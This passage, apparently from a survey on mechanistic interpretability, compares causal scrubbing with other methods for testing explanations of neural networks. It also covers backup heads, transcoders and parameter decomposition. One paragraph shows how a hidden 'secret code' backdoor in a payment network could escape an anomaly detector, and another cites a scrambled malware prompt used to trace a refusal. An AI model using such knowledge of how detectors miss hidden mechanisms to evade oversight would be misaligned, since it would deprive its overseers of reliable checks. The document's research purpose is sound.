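In the first four rows, two mistakes had balanced each other, and the adversary corrects only one of them. The adversary can't do this in the last row because, however it groups the lists, a swap from 1 to −1 is exactly as likely as the reverse within each group, so the errors of 0 and 4 always average to 2. Shlegeris suggested that searching for the worst swaps is equivalent to letting an adversary choose a join. A reply pointed out that always using the same replacement can be a stricter test than any join, and the sum with an offset is an example.

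An adversary can also change the score of an accurate hypothesis. The two-bit program's output is unrelated to the label, since it is right half the time. If a researcher claims only that, all four inputs are interchangeable and the error is 0.5. The adversary can forbid swaps on 01 and 11, where the program is always wrong, which raises the error to 0.75. Forbidding swaps on the other two inputs as well restores the original program and its error of 0.5. A change in the score therefore shows that someone has found a detail that affects the estimate, not that the first hypothesis was false, and the next detail may change the score in the other direction.

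Redwood Research also considered limiting how far a hypothesis can reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs, to discourage hypotheses that permit hardly any swaps, such as one that only copies its input. This limit might also restrain an adversary who picks out convenient items one by one, but in 2022 it was only a rough idea. Redwood Research expected that, by default, people would be unable to understand the explanations that emerged from this process, though that matters less if the explanations are for other programs to use.

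### Rewrites that don't fit together

A more basic problem with the join is that the adversary may need to rewrite the network's graph differently from the original hypothesis.

Suppose part of a network computes a(b + c). One researcher writes this as s = b + c, followed by a × s. The adversary writes it as p = ab and q = ac, followed by p + q. If a, b and c are 2, 3 and 4, both versions give 14. The first hypothesis permits replacing s with its value on another input, say 10, which changes the result to 20. The second hypothesis has no node for s. We could get 20 by setting p to 6 and q to 14, or p to 12 and q to 8, and the first hypothesis doesn't determine which.

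We could build a graph that contains both versions and averages their results. But replacing s with 10 would change the result to 17, because the average would still include the version computed from p and q. The combined graph gives the same output as the network on every input, but replacing s no longer tests the original claim.

Redwood Research has no definition for the join of two graphs that have different shapes and can't be spliced together. It calls this "a pretty bad problem" because rewriting the network is so important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

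### Explanations that later arguments can overturn

Each of these remedies catches some false hypotheses but misses others. Redwood Research doubts that any efficient method could reject every false hypothesis. It guesses that the task is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

The appendix doesn't prove this, but a hard case is easy to construct. Suppose 30 components are unimportant according to a hypothesis, and each has two possible activations, which gives over a billion combinations. The rest of the network could contain a long logical formula and change its output only when the 30 activations satisfy it. Being certain that the components never matter would require showing that no combination satisfies the formula. Deciding whether any combination does is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. If only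 one combination changes the output, 10,000 random runs would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

The earlier examples fit Redwood Research's view that explanations of networks are defeasible. In the missing inhibition example, a margin of 5 is good evidence that the rule of thumb explains the behaviour, until someone points out the inhibiting head. The estimate then drops to 3, and the missing 2 points give the researcher a reason to look for the helpful head.

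## Where the tests disagree about a correct explanation

Other tests would catch some of the false explanations that causal scrubbing accepts, but they have blind spots of their own. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared causal scrubbing with the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues and with a third method, locally consistent abstraction. They expect the methods to give similar results in practice. Still, they found explanations that some methods accept and others reject:

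| Explanation | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Full causal abstraction | Locally consistent abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented step | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Only copies the input forward | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Describes a 64-bit simulation in 32-bit arithmetic | large error | large error | large error | small error |
| Names one of two identical mechanisms | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
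| Gives five identical nodes different jobs | accepts, with one swap at a time | rejects | rejects | rejects |

An explanation that meets the full definition of causal abstraction also passes IIA and locally consistent abstraction. It might still fail causal scrubbing, because treeification can mix more inputs in one run than interventions on the ordinary graph can. Jenner and his co-authors think there are probably no other cases where passing one test guarantees passing another, though they didn't give a counterexample for every pair of methods.

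### Checking one step at a time

Locally consistent abstraction takes the condition from *Research agenda*, that simplifying and then stepping must give the same result as stepping and then simplifying, and applies it to each node of a graph. For every node of H,

f_H(τ(v)) = τ(f_L(v))

Here v is the list of values that arrive at the matching node of L, f_L is what that node computes from them, and f_H is what H computes instead. τ must leave the output value unchanged. Otherwise it could translate every output to the same value, and H would have nothing to explain.

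For example, suppose L computes m = x + y and then outputs whether m is even. H first computes whether x and y are both even or both odd, and outputs "even" if so. Let τ translate m into "true" when m is even. On the input (3, 5), m is 8, which τ translates into "true", and H also gets "true" because both numbers are odd. The next check starts from 8 in L and "true" in H, and both output "even".

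Each local check covers a single step. Full causal abstraction compares all the nodes after an intervention, while IIA and causal scrubbing compare only the output. If the local equation held exactly for every possible input, H would also pass the global test. But experimenters can check only a sample of activations and must tolerate some error, so local and global tests can give different results.

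Nobody has to supply τ in advance, since any map that satisfies the equation will do, but finding one can be hard. Suppose a node of L holds the input scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the node represents the input in H, a suitable τ exists, but finding it would mean reversing that function.

### Steps that change nothing

Suppose a network takes a whole number x, node A holds whether x is even, and the output is

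Y = x + 0 × A

Under H, A holds whether x is prime, and the output is x. Swapping A's activation never changes the output of either graph, so IIA is 100%. Every swap that causal scrubbing permits also leaves the output unchanged. But 2 and 4 produce the same activation in A, and τ would have to map it to "prime" for 2 and "not prime" for 4, so the two methods that compare internal values reject H.

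In the extreme case, the network's output never changes, so H can contain any circuit before the output and still pass the tests that compare only outputs. Preferring simpler explanations would remove A from H in this example, but Jenner and his co-authors don't know whether it would remove every disagreement between the tests.

The result of comparing internal values also depends on which maps are allowed. If A held x itself, τ could work out whether x is prime, and every method would accept the invented step. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about the program from Scheurer and colleagues that compares 1/x₁ with 1/x₂. The false explanation that the nodes hold x₁ and x₂ passes both scrubbing and IIA, but it fails a comparison of internal values if τ must be a straight-line function. For x = 1, 2 and 4, the node holds 1,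 0.5 and 0.25. The line that maps 1 to 1 and 0.5 to 2 maps 0.25 to 2.5 instead of 4. If τ is unrestricted, it can take the reciprocal of the node's value to recover x, and the false explanation passes.

### An explanation that only copies

For any network L, we can build an H with one node for each node of L. Each node of H only stores the values of all its parents, so H carries the input unchanged to the end.

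Causal scrubbing always accepts this H. Under H, all the information in every node matters, so an input can replace only itself. The experimenter therefore makes no real swaps, and the average stays the same. The other methods compare H's output with the network's, and they reject H because it outputs a copy of the input.

With a small change, H can also pass IIA, at least when L is a single chain of nodes. The changed H copies the input up to the last node and computes the right answer there. After a swap anywhere in the chain, both graphs give the answer for the source input, so IIA is 100%. H is now correct about which answer the network gives, but it places all the computation in the last node. Comparing internal values would reveal this if some earlier node in L had lost information about the input, since no τ could recover it.

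A commenter on the comparison defends causal scrubbing on this point. The commenter doesn't think the restriction to swaps that leave H unchanged is fundamental to the method, and suggests that nobody has yet got around to writing up the extension to other swaps.

### Errors that grow downstream

Suppose L simulates a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) in 64-bit arithmetic, and H is the same simulation in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps fewer digits. A double pendulum's motion is chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly.

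Suppose errors double at every step. A 32-bit number is accurate to about one part in 17 million, and 24 doublings multiply an error by about 17 million, so after 24 steps the error is about as large as the quantity itself. IIA will therefore be close to chance. Causal scrubbing also fails H, because it swaps states that agree to 32 bits, and the remaining digits soon determine where the pendulum goes.

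Locally consistent abstraction starts each check from the network's actual state, so errors never build up. Each step is off by a few parts in a hundred million, and the total over 24 steps is still tiny. Most programmers would call H an excellent description of the program, and the local test seems right about that. But H is useless for predicting where the pendulum will be after a thousand steps.

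Palumbo and colleagues make both kinds of check part of their definition of a valid explanation. They also use a second map, which turns a value in H back into activations so that the rest of the network can run on it. This gives four conditions, each of which has to hold on nearly all inputs:

| | Compare with the network's internal value | Put H's value into the network and compare outputs |
|---|---|---|
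| Run H from the input up to this step | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| Run only this step of H, from the network's own values | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

Component equivalence is essentially the local test. When there are many steps, satisfying it implies little about whether the conditions in the row above hold. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, with no overlap, H as a whole could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues observe that the best-known evidence about the modular addition network, from Nanda and co-authors, resembles the two conditions in the bottom row and includes nothing like those in the top row.

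### One mechanism out of two

In the next example the local test looks too lenient. Suppose L computes the same thing twice and takes the average:

A₁ = x²

A₂ = x²

Y = (A₁ + A₂) / 2

H includes only A₁ and equates the output with it. In an ordinary run on 3, both copies hold 9 and the output is 9, as H predicts, so the local test accepts H. If we run the network on 3 but take A₁ from a run on 5, the output is (25 + 9) / 2 = 17, while H predicts 25. IIA and full causal abstraction therefore reject H. Causal scrubbing also rejects H, because it treats A₂ as unimportant and replaces its activation with one from a random input.

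The local test accepts H only when A₁ and A₂ come from the same run. An experimenter could instead draw a separate input for each value that arrives at a node. If the two values are 9 from one run and 25 from another, L gives 17 and H gives 9, so the test rejects H. Both ways of sampling are consistent with the definition, so two people could apply the same test and disagree about H.

The same thing happens with a mechanism that ordinary inputs never trigger. Suppose L also contains a node C, which is 1 if A₁ and A₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and adds 100 × C to the output. An H that includes both copies but fixes C at 0 is right about every ordinary run. After the swap above, it predicts 17, but the network outputs 117.

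### Five nodes and a vote

With more copies, even interchange interventions can fail to detect the error. The comparison includes a network L that outputs the majority vote of five identical nodes, each of which tests whether x is between 5 and 10. In the explanation H, nodes 1 and 2 test whether x is at least 5, nodes 3 and 4 test whether x is at most 10, and only node 5 tests both. H outputs "true" if at least four of its nodes are true.

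With the inputs 1, 7 and 18, the nodes have these values:

| Input | Every node in L | Nodes 1 and 2 in H | Nodes 3 and 4 in H | Node 5 in H | Output of L and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | false | false |
| 7 | true | true | true | true | true |
| 18 | false | true | false | false | false |

Swapping one node never changes the output of L or H. In L, the other four nodes determine the output. In H, on the input 7, four nodes remain true whatever happens to the fifth. On 1 and 18, only two nodes are true, and a swap can raise that to three at most. IIA is therefore 100%, although H is wrong about four of the five nodes.

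Swapping two nodes at once exposes the mistake. If we run both graphs on 7 and take nodes 1 and 2 from a run on 1, L has three true nodes and outputs "true". H also has three but needs four, so it outputs "false". Early papers on interchange interventions changed only one node of H at a time. Later versions allow several. This creates exponentially many combinations, so experimenters have to sample them.

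Causal scrubbing finds the error by making many swaps together. If the three inputs are equally common, the ordinary average output, counting "true" as 1, is 1/3. Scrubbing then works as follows:

- **Input 1.** Nodes 1 and 2 can only come from input 1, the one input where H makes them false. Node 5 can come from 1 or 18. All three are false in L, so the output is "false".
- **Input 18.** Nodes 3 and 4 can only come from 18, and node 5 from 1 or 18. Again three nodes are false and the output is "false".
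- **Input 7.** Node 5 can only come from 7, so it is true. Nodes 1 and 2 each come from 7 or 18, and nodes 3 and 4 each come from 1 or 7, so each of the four is true half the time. The output is "true" if at least two of them are, which has probability (6 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 11/16.

The scrubbed average is 1/3 × 11/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23, so H fails. Comparing internal values reveals the error sooner, because node 1 has the same activation on inputs 1 and 18 but H gives it different values.

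### Redundant causes

The vote is a case of overdetermination, an old problem for theories of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates it with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle. If a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

A network could contain the same arrangement wherever a value levels off. Let B be the smaller of 1 and A₁ + A₂, with A₁ and A₂ both equal to 1. Removing either one leaves B at 1, so an experimenter who ablates parts one at a time would leave both out of the circuit. Ablating them together lowers B to 0, but in a real network nobody knows in advance which parts to group. The paper suggests also testing the reverse, by setting one of them to 1 on an input where both are 0. This raises B to 1 and needs no search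 over groups.

The 2024 paper added that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, since parallel parts usually add their effects and each one remains detectable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites 2024 evidence of interchangeable parallel circuits in Llama-2 7B, but circuits that can replace each other may still both add to the result.

Backups are better documented. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it first. Billy's rock did nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had been stopped. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2's circuit for picking the right name. The model prefers the right name by a margin of 2.57, and three heads produce much of that preference. Removing all three reduces the margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise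 their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs as well lowers the margin by a further 0.57.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part as long as the network is intact. For example, a network could output the larger of two nodes, s = 2 and b = 1, and have a third node, n = 1, that feeds into nothing. Removing or slightly adjusting b or n doesn't change the output. Once s is removed, b determines the output, and n still has no effect.

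Their method therefore measures how much each head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. Given one of the eight known backups and one other head, it ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model.

Not every circuit has such a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits it had found for the concept of animacy, searched again, and found no strong compact backup. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

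### Is a backup part of the explanation?

If we want to explain only what a network does on a given set of inputs, it is unclear whether the explanation should include a mechanism that never acts on those inputs. Jenner and his co-authors trace several of the disagreements to this question. To pass the global tests, an explanation H must include every mechanism that could affect the output, though it may also include invented ones. To pass the local test, H must include only real mechanisms, and these need only be enough to produce the output. Full causal abstraction requires H to include every mechanism that could affect the output and no invented ones. Jenner says he is confused about what "important for the output" should mean when nobody intends to intervene.

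Gong and colleagues argue that an explanation of a network that repairs itself has to cover the backup heads. When the main heads are removed, a circuit made up of only those heads responds differently from the full model. Adding the eight heads their method picks cuts the difference from 0.47 to 0.24. This supports their argument only for people who want to know what happens after a removal. Someone who wants to know why the intact model picks "Mary" could reply that no heads have been removed from that model.

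The examples also differ in how much the second mechanism does in ordinary runs. In the network that averages two copies, half of every output comes through A₂, so an explanation that omits it leaves out part of the computation. Node C does nothing in ordinary runs. GPT-2's backups are in between, since they already contribute 0.57 before anyone removes the main heads. One could settle part of the dispute by marking in H which mechanisms act on the stated inputs and which would act only if another part failed.

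The type of ablation also affects the result. Gong and colleagues set the main heads to zero, which can activate a backup that resampling might leave inactive, like M3 in Redwood Research's dropout example. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

### Requiring every test to pass

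One could accept an explanation only if all the methods accept it, or apply full causal abstraction to treeified graphs. Jenner regards the existing algorithms as largely historical accidents whose components could be combined in other ways. A combined test would detect the invented step, the copying explanation, the missing copy and the wrong account of the vote.

Palumbo and colleagues sketch such a test. They noticed that their conditions can miss an error when two neighbouring nodes do the same work. If H is wrong about both, and we replace only one at a time with H's version, the other node hides the mistake. Their strictest condition therefore replaces every possible set of nodes with H's versions and compares the results, and treeification makes it stricter. They concede that nobody can evaluate it efficiently.

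A stricter test makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and may force them to include so much of the network that they stop being simple. Jenner's main objection, though, is that nobody really knows how far explanations that pass strict tests will also hold on new kinds of input, as people hope they will. Testing the effects of interventions makes obvious sense for someone who plans to edit activations, but he sees no clear reason to prefer any one of these methods for predicting the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

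A strict test could cause mechanistic anomaly detection to miss the anomalies it is meant to catch. Suppose a network approves payments by checking signatures, but also approves any payment that carries a secret code, and no payment in the reference data carries one. A detector that uses the explanation "the network checks signatures" can flag a payment approved because of the code, since the explanation fails on that payment. If a strict test had forced the explanation to include the secret mechanism, the explanation would cover that approval, and the detector would not flag it.

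## Choosing the parts by rewriting the network

All the tests in the previous section start from a given graph. Jenner et al. set aside the question of how to draw it, and neither causal abstraction nor causal scrubbing includes a rule for dividing a network into nodes. The usual nodes are attention heads and MLPs because engineers write transformers that way, but training may have spread one mechanism over several heads or packed several into one. DAS addresses this by rotating the coordinates within a layer, while causal scrubbing lets researchers redraw the whole graph.

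### The permitted rewrites

Redwood Research requires only that the new graph give the same values on the dataset, but researchers mostly use a few simple rewrites.

A node can be duplicated when later parts of the network use it for different things. Suppose node N holds a number x, P uses only its sign, and Q uses only its size. With a single node, the hypothesis needs a label that covers both uses, so an activation from an input where x is −3 can be replaced only by one from another input where x is −3. With two copies, the one that feeds P can take its activation from an input where x is −8, which has the same sign, and the one that feeds Q can take its activation from an input where x is 3, which has the same size. The new hypothesis permits more swaps, so it is more specific.

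Another rewrite splits an activation into its projection onto a subspace and a remainder. For example, the activation (3, 1) has the projection (2, 2) onto the direction in which both coordinates are equal, and the remainder (1, −1). If only this direction matters, the remainder can be replaced with that of another activation, such as (3, −3) from (6, 0). The result is (5, −1). Its coordinates still sum to 4, so a later node that depends only on their sum is unaffected.

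The most flexible rewrite starts from a guess, f, about what a component computes:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

The hypothesis is that f(x) carries all the important information, so the experimenter resamples the remainder. A bad guess leaves information about x in the remainder:

| x | MLP(x) | Remainder if f(x) = 2x | Remainder if f(x) = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |
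| 3 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

If we run the network on 1 but take the remainder from 3, the good guess gives 2.2 and the bad one gives 4.2, while the true value is 2.1. Replacing only the remainder also helps with continuous features, for which exact matches between items are rare, because f(x) keeps its own value.

### Two features in one neuron

Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so some features have to share. Researchers call this superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies it in a small model whose neurons square their inputs, and Redwood Research applies causal scrubbing to the simplest case. Two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is ax₁² + bx₂², and the model has one neuron:

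output = (cx₁ + dx₂)² + e

To put numbers to this, let a and b be 1, and let each feature be 0 on 15 inputs out of 16 and otherwise 4 or −4, equally often. If the neuron ignores x₂ and sets e to 1 to get the average right, its mean squared error is 15. If it represents both features, with c = d = 1 and e = 0, the error is only 4. (Slightly smaller values of c and d, with e adjusted to match, reduce it to about 3.5.) Expanding the square gives

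output = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The first two terms are the correct answer. The last is interference between the features, which is 32 or −32 on the one input in 256 where both are active, and 0 otherwise.

The hypothesis is that the two squares explain the performance and that the interference is unexplained noise. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces the interference with its value on a random input. The mean squared error is still 4, so the hypothesis passes, although the errors now fall on different inputs. On (4, 4) the network outputs 64 instead of 32, while the scrubbed model nearly always gives the correct 32.

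This explanation would score poorly on a test that compared outputs input by input, because the mean squared difference between the scrubbed and original outputs is 8. Redwood prefers averages partly for this reason.

The success of such a hypothesis is weaker reassurance than Redwood Research suggests that the model is only tolerating the interference. Redwood argues that if the model were compensating for it, the explanation would have to include the compensation. But a hypothesis can pass without including it. Suppose another component adds −x₁x₂, which halves the interference and lowers the true error to 1. If the hypothesis keeps this correction on the present input but resamples the interference, the error rises to 5 and reveals the omission. If the hypothesis puts the correction into the unexplained remainder too, both come from the same random input. The error is then 1, as in the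 real network, so the hypothesis passes even though it leaves the correction unexplained.

Resampling parts of the interference separately would make the error look too small, as in the earlier example of separated noise.

The rewritten graph can also be very large. If 100 features share a neuron, expanding the square gives 100 squared terms and 4,950 interference terms. Redwood accepts that the explanation will be about as large as a version of the network with separate components for every feature, and doubts this can be avoided. The method can test a proposed list of features but can't find the features itself.

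### When the rewrite replaces the computation

On the input (4, 0), the scrubbed model sometimes outputs 16 − 32 = −16. The original neuron outputs a square, which is never negative. The swap makes sense in the expanded formula but doesn't correspond to anything that could happen in the neuron.

More drastic rewrites lose all connection with the original steps. Redwood Research points out that one could replace the whole function with a lookup table, or with the constant 0 if f is the loss and the network makes no errors. It answers that causal scrubbing is meant to check whether a given interpretation is faithful, not to ensure that it is mechanistic.

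That answer is incomplete because the check applies to the rewritten graph. Suppose a network sorts lists by quicksort. Mergesort gives the same outputs, so the rule lets us rewrite L as mergesort, and a detailed mergesort hypothesis then passes every swap. Adding nodes to H helps causal scrubbing distinguish the two algorithms only if L still contains the steps of quicksort. Unrestricted rewriting therefore creates much the same problem as the unrestricted recodings that Sutter and colleagues studied.

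In the comments on the comparison by Jenner and his co-authors, one person saw the freedom to rewrite as a strength of causal scrubbing, because there is no reason to think that attention heads are the right units. This commenter argued that treeification makes the method more expressive, since a researcher can claim that a head matters to one later head and to nothing else. The person who replied agreed about treeification but not about arbitrary rewrites. They argued that arbitrary rewrites allow more hypotheses, but that these are no longer precise claims about the original computation. They were also unsure what counts as a rewrite if the original computation has no canonical graph.

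The commenter agreed that there may be no canonical graph, and didn't think people inherently care about the graph. It describes causal relationships and breaks the network into pieces that are easier to search and reason about. But the commenter granted that some uses require limits on rewriting. Suppose a network predicts the readings of several sensors that guard a diamond, and one internal representation of the diamond feeds all the predictions. Someone looking for anomalies might rely on that common source, but a rewrite that gave each sensor its own copy of the representation would hide the fact that the predictions share one.

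A formal language could require every rewrite to preserve the original activations. The common rewrites do, since a copied node equals the original and the terms of a split node add up to it. Rewriting quicksort as mergesort does not, because quicksort's half-sorted lists disappear. The rule would still allow a lookup table inside a single node, with f(x) listing every value of MLP(x) and a remainder of 0. A reader would then know which activations the network passes on, but not how it computes them.

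### Replacement models and error terms

To write an MLP as f plus a remainder, someone has to think of f. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to supply f. It predicts the outputs of the MLPs from a small number of active features. Each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. Training penalises both inaccurate predictions and large numbers of active features.

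Substituting these predictions for every MLP gives a replacement model. The largest version for an 18-layer model gave the same next word as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a narrow set of prompts, so the two figures aren't comparable.

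Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They add the remainder to each prediction as a constant and freeze the attention patterns and the divisors that normalise the network's activations. The local model then reproduces the original exactly. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that prompt, because the remainders are specific to it.

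Suppose an MLP computes x² and the transcoder predicts 2x. On input 3, the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder predicts 6, so the remainder is 3, and the local model adds it back to get the correct 9. If we change the input to 4 and keep the remainder at 3, the local model gives 11 while the MLP gives 16. A transcoder that always predicted 0 would also match on input 3, with a remainder of 9, so exact agreement on the prompt is no evidence for the explanation.

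The team draws the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input words, possible outputs and errors (the remainders). Each arrow shows how much one node adds to another. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't explain what they add. If a feature receives 3 from another feature, 1 from an input word and 2 from an error node, a third of its input is unexplained. When the team scrambled the spelling of a request for malware and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace why the model refused.

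With error nodes, a formal language could mark part of a network's computation as unexplained without treating it as noise. Causal scrubbing resamples the unexplained part to test whether its details matter. An attribution graph holds that part fixed and involves no claim about it, but as a result the graph covers only a single prompt.

Like any network trained to imitate another, a transcoder may also have readable parts that correspond to nothing in the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises this objection but acknowledges that experiments on the original model are a partly independent check, because a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

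In such experiments, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also made matching changes in the local and original models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs may therefore be a reasonable guide to short steps but a poor guide to long chains of effects.

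One possible reason is that a cross-layer feature can replace a whole chain of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the graph misrepresents that process.

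It is also unclear how much better these features are than ordinary neurons. In the Anthropic team's evaluations, both kinds of transcoder did much better than a baseline that kept only strongly active neurons. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models matched the way an MLP's output responds to tiny changes in its input. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below a small selection of the MLP's own neurons, and the transcoder features that resembled neurons accounted for nearly all of the match.

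The size of the transcoder also affects the parts. The Anthropic team found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. Features became more specialised as the transcoder grew. The researchers grouped related features by hand.

Freezing attention also leaves the attention pattern unexplained. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the mechanism.

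### Decomposing the weights

A network's weights determine how it computes its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that splits the weights into components, each a candidate for one mechanism. Every component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the memory needed by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction in the activations and writes to one direction.

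Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to an entire small language model (67 million parameters). The pieces, together with a leftover piece for each matrix, must add up to the original weights. As few pieces as possible should be necessary on any input, and the others should be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination.

The last condition is stricter than removing all the unnecessary pieces at once. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both count as necessary.

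This condition also excludes a kind of lookup table. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3 and was trained only on the inputs 1 and 2. We could split its weight into a piece of 3 for input 1, a piece of 3 for input 2 and a leftover of −3. The pieces sum to 3, and each input needs only its own piece. But removing only the leftover on input 1 gives an output of 6 instead of 3, so the decomposition fails. In a real network, the same trick could give every training input its own made-up piece.

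The main benefit for a formal language is that explanations can be combined. If one set of pieces explains the network on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the union of the two sets should explain it on both. The pieces also stay within the original architecture. In the neuron with two features, we can split the weights (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the first piece is necessary on (4, 0), and both are necessary on (4, 4). The interference is then what the neuron does when both pieces are active, and removing pieces cannot produce an output of −16.

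However, the method doesn't choose the parts automatically. In an example with 256 inputs, each feature is active on 16 inputs, and both are active on one of them. If the weights (1, 1) are left whole, they are necessary on 31 inputs, whereas the two separate pieces are necessary 32 times in total. A penalty on the number of necessary pieces is therefore slightly lower if the weights are left whole. Bushnaq and colleagues add a second penalty to favour rarely used pieces, equal to n × log₂(1 + n) for a piece that is necessary n times. This comes to 155 for the whole and about 131 for the two pieces. The total penalty is lower for the split if the second penalty's coefficient is more than about a twenty-fourth of the first's. The researchers choose both coefficients, and they say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is.

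Decomposing the language model produced about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each position in a text. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which supports the commenter's doubt that heads are natural units. Removing the leftovers raised the model's loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the necessary pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for "necessary", so the pieces classed as unnecessary still contribute to the model's predictions.

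Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging removals of supposedly unnecessary pieces. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the original model's predictions was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Removing some combinations of these pieces therefore changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want explanations to be robust to every possible removal, because an adversary could exploit random interference in unused parts of the network and force the explanation to include them. They suggest requiring enough robustness for the removals that people are likely to make in practice, but they don't know how much that is.

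Their comparison with transcoders is inconclusive. When they trained each method on its usual objective, their method gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of parts in use. When they trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, their method no longer had a consistent lead, although it depended less on its training objective.

Even a perfect decomposition would only provide the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues also draw attribution graphs to show how the parts interact, but they acknowledge that nobody can compute the network's output from such a graph without running the network. The graph shows how strongly one part influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, so it can't serve as H. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how the parts combine inside the MLPs' non-linear functions, and so far the interactions look simpler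 than the worst case.

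## What a score for a partly correct explanation means

Bushnaq and colleagues' language model predicted text somewhat worse when it ran with only the pieces they had classed as necessary. Explanations of trained networks nearly always leave some error like this, so a formal language needs a way to score partly correct explanations, and people have to be able to tell from the score what an explanation can be used for.

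### Loss recovered

Redwood Research grades an explanation by comparing the network's original loss, its loss after causal scrubbing, and its loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

loss recovered = (shuffled − scrubbed) / (shuffled − original)

If the shuffled loss is 5, the original loss 1 and the scrubbed loss 2, the score is 3/4, or 75%.

The score can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%, so it isn't strictly a share of the behaviour. A scrubbed loss of 0.5 would give 112.5%, and a scrubbed loss of 6 would give −25%. The score exceeds 100% when the swaps remove errors, for instance by letting two linked errors cancel. It is negative when the swaps make the answers worse than unrelated answers would be. Redwood Research calls the percentage an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and says it isn't very meaningful as a fraction. Scores closer to 100% are better, so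 110% is no better than 90%.

The shuffled-label baseline is also easy to beat. A confident network scored against the answers to other questions does worse than someone who knows only how common each answer is. Redwood Research chose this baseline because it wants to explain why the network makes its guesses. Someone who knows nothing about the network could propose that its inputs and outputs are unrelated, and that hypothesis scores exactly 0%.

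### The parenthesis checker

In 2022 Redwood Research tested its explanation of a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The network decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses balances. A string balances if it has equal numbers of each kind and if, reading from right to left, the opening parentheses never outnumber the closing ones. The explanation made three claims:

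1. Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the numbers are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The third checks the running count.
2. The first two heads rely only on what the network holds at the first parenthesis, which comes from one earlier head and from the parenthesis itself.
3. The third head combines separate checks of the running count at every position.

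The original loss was 0.0003, and the loss with shuffled labels was 4.30. Only 26% of the strings balance, so a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573. The table compares the scores that Redwood Research reported with the scores we get if that constant guess counts as 0%:

| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Score if a constant guess is 0% | Accuracy |
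|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 8% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 82% |

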